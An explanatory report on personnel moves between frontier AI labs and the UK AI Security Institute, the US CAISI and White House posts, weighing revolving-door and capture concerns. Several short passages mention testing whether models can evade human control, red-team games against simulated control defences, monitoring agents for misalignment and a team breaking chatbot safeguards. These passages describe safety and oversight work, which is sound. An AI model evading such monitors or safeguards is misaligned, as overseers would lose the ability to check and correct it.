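# Staff moves between frontier AI labs and government AI bodies, and the influence that travels with them

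## What are the government AI bodies, and how could a lab's influence reach them through people?

Since 2023 the British and American governments have set up small public bodies to test the most capable AI systems, staffed partly by people who used to build such systems at frontier labs. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) dates the take-off of safety evaluation (testing what a model can do and whether that is dangerous) to late 2022 and early 2023, and places it in industry and a few nonprofit research groups. Governments that wanted people with this skill in 2023 therefore had few other places to find them.

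The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 used "frontier" to describe general-purpose models that match or surpass the most advanced ones of the day, so a company can leave the frontier if its rivals train better models and it doesn't.

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that oversee it or buy from it. The worry is that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. A list of job changes is enough to show a revolving door, but showing capture also requires knowing what the body would have done with other staff.

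### Two testing institutes and their many names

Former frontier lab employees ("lab alumni") who move into government mainly go to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or a loose set of advisory posts around the White House. The first two are testing institutes, and older documents use their previous names.

| Date | UK body | US body |
|---|---|---|
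| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By October 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described the US body's renaming in June 2025 as a shift in policy from the Biden administration's emphasis on safety towards competitiveness. The body got its newest name after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI here means the US body under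 all its names.

### What UK AISI does

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its mid-2026 public profile, it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Those staff test leading models before and after release to find out how much a model helps with a cyber attack, how well the developer's safeguards resist misuse, and whether the model can copy itself or evade human control. They also publish research, award grants, brief ministers and advise the companies. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to the labs' development methods and help the labs make their own safety decisions, so influence runs in both directions.

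Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, and that only legislation could change this. It therefore relies on the labs' goodwill, which proved fragile in September 2026. According to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. How much access the institute lost is unclear. Ministers never confirmed a general loss, according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute disclosed a narrower restriction, saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to one model, Mythos 5.1.

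In October the British AI minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the minister's package included no new regulatory powers, no timetable and no obligations on developers.

The institute does have the attention of ministers. In late November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham repeated their conclusion to a parliamentary committee, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. He also announced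 a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his view to talks with the institute and with the leaders of the labs over the preceding days. Anyone tracing a lab's influence on British policy has to consider both channels, since both reached the prime minister in the same week.

### What CAISI does

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the tasks CAISI received in 2025. CAISI is industry's primary point of contact in the federal government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign adversaries' AI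 systems. It also represents American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

That last task complicates any charge of capture. A CAISI official who defends American AI companies against foreign rules is following written instructions from an elected administration, so the influence of a former lab employee isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

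CAISI's practical work resembles the British institute's. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes how CAISI and UK AISI together looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, after which both companies published accounts of their improvements. In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these are also voluntary, and members of a consortium attached to NIST commented on them.

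By that autumn CAISI was struggling. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. CAISI also stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published by CNA, gives the stated reason as poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A researcher who joins CAISI from a lab therefore works at some distance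 from the people who make the decisions.

### The White House posts

Posts around the president have no fixed form. Trump began his second term with an "AI czar" and a senior AI policy adviser, who both came from technology investment rather than a frontier lab. Both had stepped down by the autumn of 2026. In October he put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes a group that coordinates federal dealings with AI companies and the public, reports to the president and his chief of staff, and must produce a study of risks and opportunities within 120 days. The administration does not present it as a regulator. An adviser's influence depends on the president, who can sign orders and may or may not take the advice.

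So far the government has mostly used those orders to make requests of the labs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which the government asks participating developers for early access to certain models, for up to 30 days before they release them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models qualify and decides which ones meet it, and the federation criticises the lack of any outside check. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

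The same person can work at an institute and hold an advisory post. In mid-2026, UK AISI's chief technology officer, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

### What a lab could gain from bodies without powers

The European Union's AI Office regulates the whole AI market of the Union. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has regulatory powers, so a lab cannot win a licence or escape a fine by influencing them. It could gain a milder reading of a test result, silence about a bad one, standards that match what it already does, or favourable advice to a minister who is considering legislation. Araujo and colleagues report that critics also worry that comfortable voluntary cooperation may weaken support for binding rules. They also give the counterargument that the institutes can work closely with companies at less risk if they stick to research and leave regulation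 to other agencies.

Labs can influence these institutes without any staff moves. An institute without legal power needs a lab's consent to see its unreleased models, so its officials have the same reason to keep that consent whether or not they used to work in the industry. If UK AISI or CAISI treated the labs gently, that alone would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of hiring from the labs.

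### Three routes through people

The first way a move could carry influence is through hope of a later job. An official who expects to apply to a lab in two years has a reason not to offend it now. The temptation is plausible because UK AISI, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, recruits its technical staff on lower salaries than the private sector offers. Even a career civil servant who has never worked at a lab can hope for an offer, though the lab must be hiring, and be worth joining, when the official is ready to leave. If this were happening, one would expect officials' decisions to become more lenient as their departure approached, or labs to favour the officials who had treated them best.

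Personal ties are the second route. Former colleagues answer each other's messages, and a company with a former employee inside an institute may hear of a plan early, or get the chance to explain an awkward test result before anyone writes it up. This access counts as influence through people only if it exceeds what the company's position would have earned anyway. Burnham spoke to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026 and planned a call with the head of OpenAI. The obvious explanation is that these men run frontier AI companies, which would hold even if none of their former employees worked for the British state.

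The third route is habits of thought. A former lab employee may, in good faith, bring into government ideas they learned at the lab about which dangers matter, what a good test looks like and how much certainty to demand before a release. The harmful version is called cultural capture, which works through shared outlook, identity and social ties, without bribes or job offers. It overlaps with the second route because it includes social ties, but an official can share a firm's outlook without having spoken to anyone there for years.

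From outside, it can be hard to tell whether the institutes' choice of work reflects expertise or cultural capture. Their core activity is testing models for dangerous capabilities, a method developed partly inside the labs. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues argue that developers can game such tests, that the tests neglect bias and fairness, and that they examine a model apart from the places where people use it. A staff of consumer lawyers might have started with different work. But the governments at Bletchley named cyber security and biotechnology as particular concerns in their own declaration, and the state hired researchers for the same knowledge that might narrow their view.

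### The company's influence and the individual's

A company has influence when it gets what it wants, but a former employee may use their own influence to get something the company opposes. People who write about the revolving door often treat the two kinds of influence as one. That is understandable when the former employee is a lobbyist, but it is a poor assumption about researchers who left a lab because they disagreed with it.

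A person's influence is most visibly separate from their lab's when they resign with a public warning. The Associated Press reports that a little-known Anthropic engineer did this in 2026, and that Trump then made a series of policy changes. This sequence does not prove that the warning caused the changes. If it did, the influence came from someone who had just left the company and had taken no government post. It is also unclear whether the engineer got the result they wanted, since Trump gave his new Super Intelligence Force the job of keeping America in the lead.

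A lab's influence is harder to identify when the lab and its former employee agree than when they disagree. Suppose a lab prefers voluntary testing to licensing, and a former employee, now an official, recommends voluntary testing. The lab may have shaped that opinion, the employee may have held it before joining the lab, or the minister may have chosen voluntary testing before hearing from either. To attribute the policy to the lab, one would have to show that the lab preferred it, that the official moved policy towards it, and that policy would otherwise have been different.

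Another complication is that a lab's ideas can influence government after the lab stops supporting them. Several labs have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that call for stronger safeguards, or a halt, if models develop dangerous capabilities. A government might copy the terms of one into a standard after the lab that wrote it had come to find them inconvenient. The lab would then have to live with a rule that it had shaped but no longer wanted.

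These distinctions matter to an argument about unilateral pauses, in which one developer stops building more capable models while its rivals continue. A common objection is that governments listen to companies at the frontier, so a developer that paused would lose its influence on policy. One reply is that its people and ideas would already be in government and would go on shaping decisions there. But would that influence last after the lab stopped building frontier models, and would it still be the company's, or only that of individuals who once worked there?

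## Who has moved between the frontier labs and the UK AI Security Institute?

Most of the public record of moves from frontier labs to UK AISI concerns two people. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and became the institute's research director and later its chief scientist. Jade Leung left OpenAI and became its chief technology officer. By the end of 2026 both had given up those posts, and neither had returned to a lab.

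The labs' chief executives influenced the institute before it recruited leaders from OpenAI and DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was improving at a pace that surprised even them. The first recruits came from outside the labs. According to summaries of early progress reports on the institute's website, by September 2023 the taskforce had signed up an advisory board of national security and machine learning experts, along with professors from Cambridge and Oxford. Leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had joined by the end of October, and leaders from DeepMind and Oxford had joined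 by February 2024.

### Geoffrey Irving

Irving had worked at three AI labs before he joined the government. He was at Google Brain, Google's former AI research group, and then spent two years at OpenAI, where he led a group called the Reflection Team. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.)

He says he left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024. Between those dates, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reported his appointment as research director and described him as a current DeepMind employee, so it is unclear when his employment there ended. In *Reflections on AISI*, the essay he wrote on leaving the institute in 2026, he says he took a break between the two jobs for family travel and some mathematics. He doesn't mention any compulsory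 waiting period.

Irving argued in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI. He thought that most people at the labs meant well, but that the market constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. He also believed that technical people who worked close to policy were even scarcer than safety researchers in general, so he would have more effect at the institute than on a lab's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one agreed with him.

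Irving had a personal reason too. Safety research inside a lab also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits justified this in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

Irving expected the move to take him away from research. He thought most of the safety work he would have wanted to do belonged inside a lab, which had the computing power and access to models, and that in government he would advise on policy. He later called this a "bad take" and partly blamed his lab "blinders". While deciding, he asked what he would do at the institute if other people already handled the evaluations. When someone asked what he thought, he filled a whiteboard with topics.

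Soon after he arrived, he helped start a team for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising on them and 20% on everything else, such as the statistics of evaluations and forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams. He also advised on diplomacy, including the wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

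The institute later split the safety case team because different risks needed different work. Developers agreed on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon and already had safeguards against it, so the institute's researchers could try to break those safeguards. Experts disagreed about whether a model could escape human control, and no developer had defences against this when the institute took up the problem. Its researchers therefore played games in which one side built a simulated defence and the other tried to beat it. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems against this risk. He doesn't claim that the institute's work led to them, but the government was studying this kind of defence before the labs used it.

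Both essays are also recruitment material, which is a reason to discount their praise for the institute a little. The first ends with an invitation to apply, and the second is a call for experienced researchers to come and do his job. Irving also writes that much of the institute's influence on policy happens behind the scenes, which outsiders cannot check.

He left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and said he would keep advising the institute. His next job was at Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit he co-founded that does alignment research and first launched as Sequent. Its founders hope to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. The founding team includes two other members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of their colleagues have joined since. That team had run the Alignment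 Project, a fund for outside research. According to AISI, the fund supported 60 projects and had £27 million by February 2026. The British government therefore lost part of a specialist team to a nonprofit rather than a lab.

The founders of Resolution gave two reasons for not joining a lab, though it would have given them easier access to models. They said they might need to "yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment, which would be easier from outside. They also thought safety research at the labs had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Their independence has limits, since they expect labs may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that lack strong security. They also hope to work with the labs on specific projects.

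Long before he went into government, Irving argued with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving described the argument in a podcast interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well when developers scaled it up. Irving doubted this would hold once models became more capable than people, and he still does. A government that hires from a lab may therefore hire someone whose view did not prevail there. In the same interview, Irving said that the right time to slow down AI development had already passed, but that it would be hard for any one developer to slow down alone.

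### Jade Leung

Leung's background is in policy. Capacity's *Ex-OpenAI exec named UK Prime Minister's new AI advisor* reports that she was head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, for more than two years. She then spent just under three years at OpenAI, first as a governance and policy adviser and finally as governance lead. National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser* dates her time there to 2021–2023. She worked on AI governance before joining OpenAI, so her views may not have come from the company.

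Accounts differ on when she became chief technology officer. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, writes that she left OpenAI in 2023 to take the post, while according to AISI's summaries, she was appointed between February and May 2024. She was probably among the recruits from OpenAI in October 2023 and got the title later, but the summaries don't name those recruits.

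In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Jade Leung his AI adviser in place of Matt Clifford. She split her time between Downing Street and the institute and reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary. The official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), describes a job that went beyond safety. She was to help the country prepare for the effects of AI and benefit from it, as part of the government's plan for economic growth.

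That job brought her close to the commercial interests of her former employer. When she left, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building up the institute, with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine, and with establishing AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster approvals and access to power. One of the first big projects in the zones was a campus by OpenAI and Nscale, a British cloud company. OpenAI pulled out earlier in 2026, blaming regulation and high energy prices, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

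The government's notices don't say whether Leung was involved in that project, and OpenAI's complaints don't suggest it got special treatment. But a former OpenAI employee was advising the prime minister while OpenAI was planning a large investment under a government programme she had helped set up. Recusal (withdrawing from decisions in which one has a conflicting interest) is meant for situations like this.

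Leung stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. She therefore still has influence on the British government, but a much smaller role in running the institute.

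Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July, had still not filled the adviser's post by late October. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes a job that would cover frontier AI, AI's effect on employment and its use in public services. That range wouldn't obviously favour a candidate from a lab.

### Chris Summerfield and the professors

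Chris Summerfield may also have worked at a frontier lab before joining the institute, but the notices of his appointment don't establish it. Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who had written a book on how studying the brain could help people build AI. Neither the college nor UKTN, which reported his hiring alongside Irving's, mentions a job at DeepMind.

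Summerfield also kept his post at the University of Oxford, whose page *Christopher Summerfield* lists the professorship and the institute job together. It isn't clear whether he still works at the institute, although it has described Yarin Gal, another professor who held the role, as a "former" research director. A professor who keeps a university post can return to it, so he needs a job at a lab less than a researcher who gave up such a post.

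### Where people went after the institute

Tomek Korbak is the clearest case of someone who moved from the institute to a lab. In *Tomek Korbak*, his profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he writes that he worked at Anthropic on training models to be honest, then at UK AISI on safety cases and on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. He now works at OpenAI, where he monitors AI agents for signs of misalignment. A profile by the research group FAR.AI, also titled *Tomek Korbak*, confirms the OpenAI job.

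Korbak went to OpenAI, a competitor of the lab he had left, and he seems to have taken his field of research with him. His case shows that working at the institute doesn't rule out a later job at a lab, which makes it more plausible that some officials hope for one. It doesn't show that he treated OpenAI leniently while he was at the institute, or that OpenAI hired him for anything other than his skills.

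Other staff left for other organisations. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on testing models before their release, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI and then to 80,000 Hours, where he conducted the interview with Irving. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy with the institute's executives, was due to become chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026, according to the foundation's announcement, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

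These cases don't show whether most people who leave avoid the labs, because some moves are more public than others. A nonprofit usually announces its new chief executive, and founders write essays about why they started an organisation, but an engineer who joins OpenAI may only update an online profile. The institute doesn't appear to publish figures on where its staff go, so Korbak may be one of many or one of only a few who joined a lab.

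### How the institute recruited

The Star reports that institute staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year in 2026, and that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times that maximum.

Within those limits, the government adjusted its usual pay system. According to AISI's recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which counts as ordinary pay. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, a high rate, but the page mentions no contribution on the allowance.

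Low pay tends to put off people who mainly want money and attract those who care about the work or earned enough at a lab to afford the cut. Some staff called their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expected to leave after a while.

The institute's hiring process for technical staff differs from the usual civil service one, though it still follows civil service requirements. Candidates submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. It doesn't insist on the rigid answer formats that civil service interviews often use. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

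The two lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves to London from an American lab can start in a job that doesn't need vetting, but will normally have to wait for access to the institute's more sensitive work, including classified work.

In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more people. Its agreements with the American institute in 2024 and 2025 provided for staff exchanges. On its recruitment page, the institute mentions people on secondment, a temporary loan from another employer, but doesn't list the employers. Their names would matter because a person on loan from a company normally goes back to it, whereas Irving and Leung had left theirs.

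Ministers and managers both tried to attract lab researchers. When the government announced Irving's appointment, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that Britain could lead in AI safety only if it attracted the world's best safety researchers. The recruitment page offers access to models before their release, a chance to influence how governments deal with AI, and research "without product pressure". Irving made a similar case in his first essay, writing that it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

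Some recruits never worked at a lab. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that tries to break through the safeguards on AI models, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. By May 2026 his team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, which took about six hours.

### How many of the staff are lab alumni?

No public source seems to give the share of AISI's technical staff who used to work at a frontier lab. In 2024, AISI described a technical staff of more than 30 that included "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford", without giving a number for each. A photo caption in The Star describes the institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", but the article says the institute's employees came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

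The institute's total headcount is also imprecise. It had 24 researchers in February 2024, when it planned to triple that number within the year. The Star counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that the institute had grown "from dozens to hundreds". Determining whether lab alumni dominate the institute or are a small minority would require counting them person by person.

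An early AISI team page lists six leaders: a director, a chair, a chief technology officer and three research directors. Two, Leung and Irving, had clearly come from frontier labs. Both held senior technical posts and could shape what the institute studied and how, while others ran the organisation and dealt with ministers.

### The directors and the chair

None of the institute's three directors came from a lab. The first, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked on Brexit, on the government's Covid response and in the prime minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. In August 2025 he became the interim head of AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A year later he moved to lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*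 (2026).

His replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment in autumn 2025 as a sign that the institute would concentrate on national security. Lab alumni may not be the reason for the institute's focus on cyber attacks and biological weapons, since a senior GCHQ official would probably have arrived with similar priorities.

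Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete would succeed him. De Zoete had advised an education secretary, worked for the campaign to leave the European Union and founded companies that helped households cut their bills. As Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, he led work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

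De Zoete returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, a job that included attracting investors to Britain. At the time, he described himself as an investor in more than a hundred start-ups. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that the department would not say whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else, but said it had followed the recruitment rules. De Zoete, who runs the institute, has never been a lab employee, but he does have ties to the technology industry.

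Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, is a career civil servant. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety at the taskforce in 2023 and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. By the time he and de Zoete wrote to Burnham about the risks of AI in November 2026, the institute was describing both men as its directors. Neither had come from a lab, so their warning was not a case of former lab employees speaking for the institute.

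The chair, Ian Hogarth, had the strongest known financial tie to a lab. He is a technology investor who helped found the institute, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. The Star puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reports that it could soon reach $900 billion, so he probably gave up a large gain by selling. A list of former lab employees can therefore miss some of the people with the most to gain from a lab's success.

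The institute's leadership now includes fewer people known to have worked at frontier labs than it did in 2024. The table lists the most recent holder of each main post as of the end of November 2026.

| Post | Latest known holder | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Technology investor |
| Vice-chair | Jade Leung | AI policy research, then OpenAI |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | Political adviser, company founder and investor |
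| Chief strategy officer | Nate Burnikell | Civil servant |
| Chief technology officer | Leung until the end of September 2026; successor unclear | |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving until 2026; successor unclear | |
| Prime Minister's AI adviser | Leung until the end of September 2026; vacant in late October | |

When Burnham took office in July, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute. The institute's website still placed it there at the end of November, but it had moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Hogarth warned at the time of the move that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

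## Who has moved between the frontier labs and the US institute or the White House?

The public record seems to contain only two people who went from a frontier lab to a senior post at the US institute. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI in April 2026, but the administration changed its mind and he lasted a few days at most. In the other direction, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired dozens of former American officials, though few of them seem to have worked on testing AI models.

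### Paul Christiano and the objections at NIST

Christiano joined the government about three years after leaving OpenAI, where he led a team that worked on aligning language models. There he also helped develop the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which companies later used to build chatbots. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its evaluations team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities and later became a separate organisation, METR.

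In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei published an OpenAI paper proposing that two AI systems argue against each other so that a person could judge which was right. By the spring of 2024 Irving was research director of UK AISI, Christiano was about to take charge of AI safety at its American counterpart, and Amodei ran Anthropic, whose models both institutes wanted to test. If personal ties carried a lab's influence into the institutes, the ties between these three are a likely place to find it. But Irving and Amodei disagreed about alignment even at OpenAI, and we can't tell from a shared paper who persuaded whom.

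Christiano's critics inside NIST worried about a different connection, his ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. At least two anonymous sources described a fear that his ties to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. He had said publicly that he saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died.

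This was close to a complaint about cultural capture, except that the staff suspected effective altruism, rather than his old employer, of shaping his outlook. The two influences are hard to separate, since the movement had followers at several of the labs.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the appointment anyway on 16 April 2024. Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. No wave of resignations became public. Perhaps only a few people had threatened to resign, or perhaps they changed their minds, and two anonymous sources are too few to settle which. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

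Even in 2024, Christiano was unusual among the institute's leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, came from the White House's National Economic Council. The others Raimondo named alongside him came mostly from universities and elsewhere in government.

### Collin Burns

Burns was a technical researcher, like Christiano, but he came almost straight from a lab. At OpenAI he was lead author on a 2023 paper that tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. He then joined Anthropic, his most recent employer when the Commerce Department picked him to direct CAISI.

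The timing was bad for anyone who had worked at Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, talks between the company and the Pentagon had broken down over how the military could use Anthropic's AI in classified settings. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use, but Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries. Lawsuits followed, the Pentagon signed deals with other frontier labs, and the White House at one point considered an executive order against the company.

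The Washington Post reported that officials demanded Burns's resignation after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight* gives the same reason and says he had been director for four days. The Associated Press also reports that he was fired within days, but gives no reason.

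The Commerce Department's version is gentler. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative Daily Signal on 23 April, reported that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Her sources were unnamed, including a Commerce official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a note on the article, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI, which implies that he was already there. Mitchell kept to the onboarding account in July, in *SCOOP*.

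The two versions may describe the same four days, since a person can formally hold a job while still filling in its paperwork. A department that has just dropped its own choice also has a reason to say he never quite started. The main disagreement is over who made the decision and why. The Post attributed it to the White House and to Burns's tie to Anthropic. The Commerce official gave no reason, and neither account suggests that anyone doubted Burns's ability. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances better, though it is odd because his time at Anthropic was no secret and the White House could have found out about it before he was hired.

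Commerce may have chosen Burns without consulting the White House closely. CNA, relaying The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, which would have been in April, around the time Burns lost the job. It is unclear from the reports which came first, so the invitation may have been a cause of his removal, a result of it, or neither.

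Nothing suggests that Burns had any part in Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and he may or may not have agreed with the company's position. If the Post is right, the White House treated him as if he still represented Anthropic, and because the company had fallen out of favour, he lost a job in which he might have been useful to the government. Other parts of the government were less strict about the company itself. Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

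### CAISI without a lab researcher at its head

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career in government science. He holds a doctorate in neuroscience, worked at the Office of Naval Research for more than seven years, and directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Financial Express's summary of his CV includes no AI company.

Within two months Fall was negotiating with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's strongest models, because it feared their use in cyber attacks, and Anthropic had to stop offering them to foreign users. Politico reported at the time that Fall was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic then said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards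 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

That is the company's own summary of a government test, so it deserves some caution. Still, Anthropic got a finding it could advertise from an institute whose director had no known tie to the company, about two months after the administration had turned away a director who had one. If Burns had been in charge, people would probably have attributed the same result to his old job.

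Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. The department hadn't described it that way in April, when its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Straight Arrow News counted him as the third head of testing to leave in about a year.

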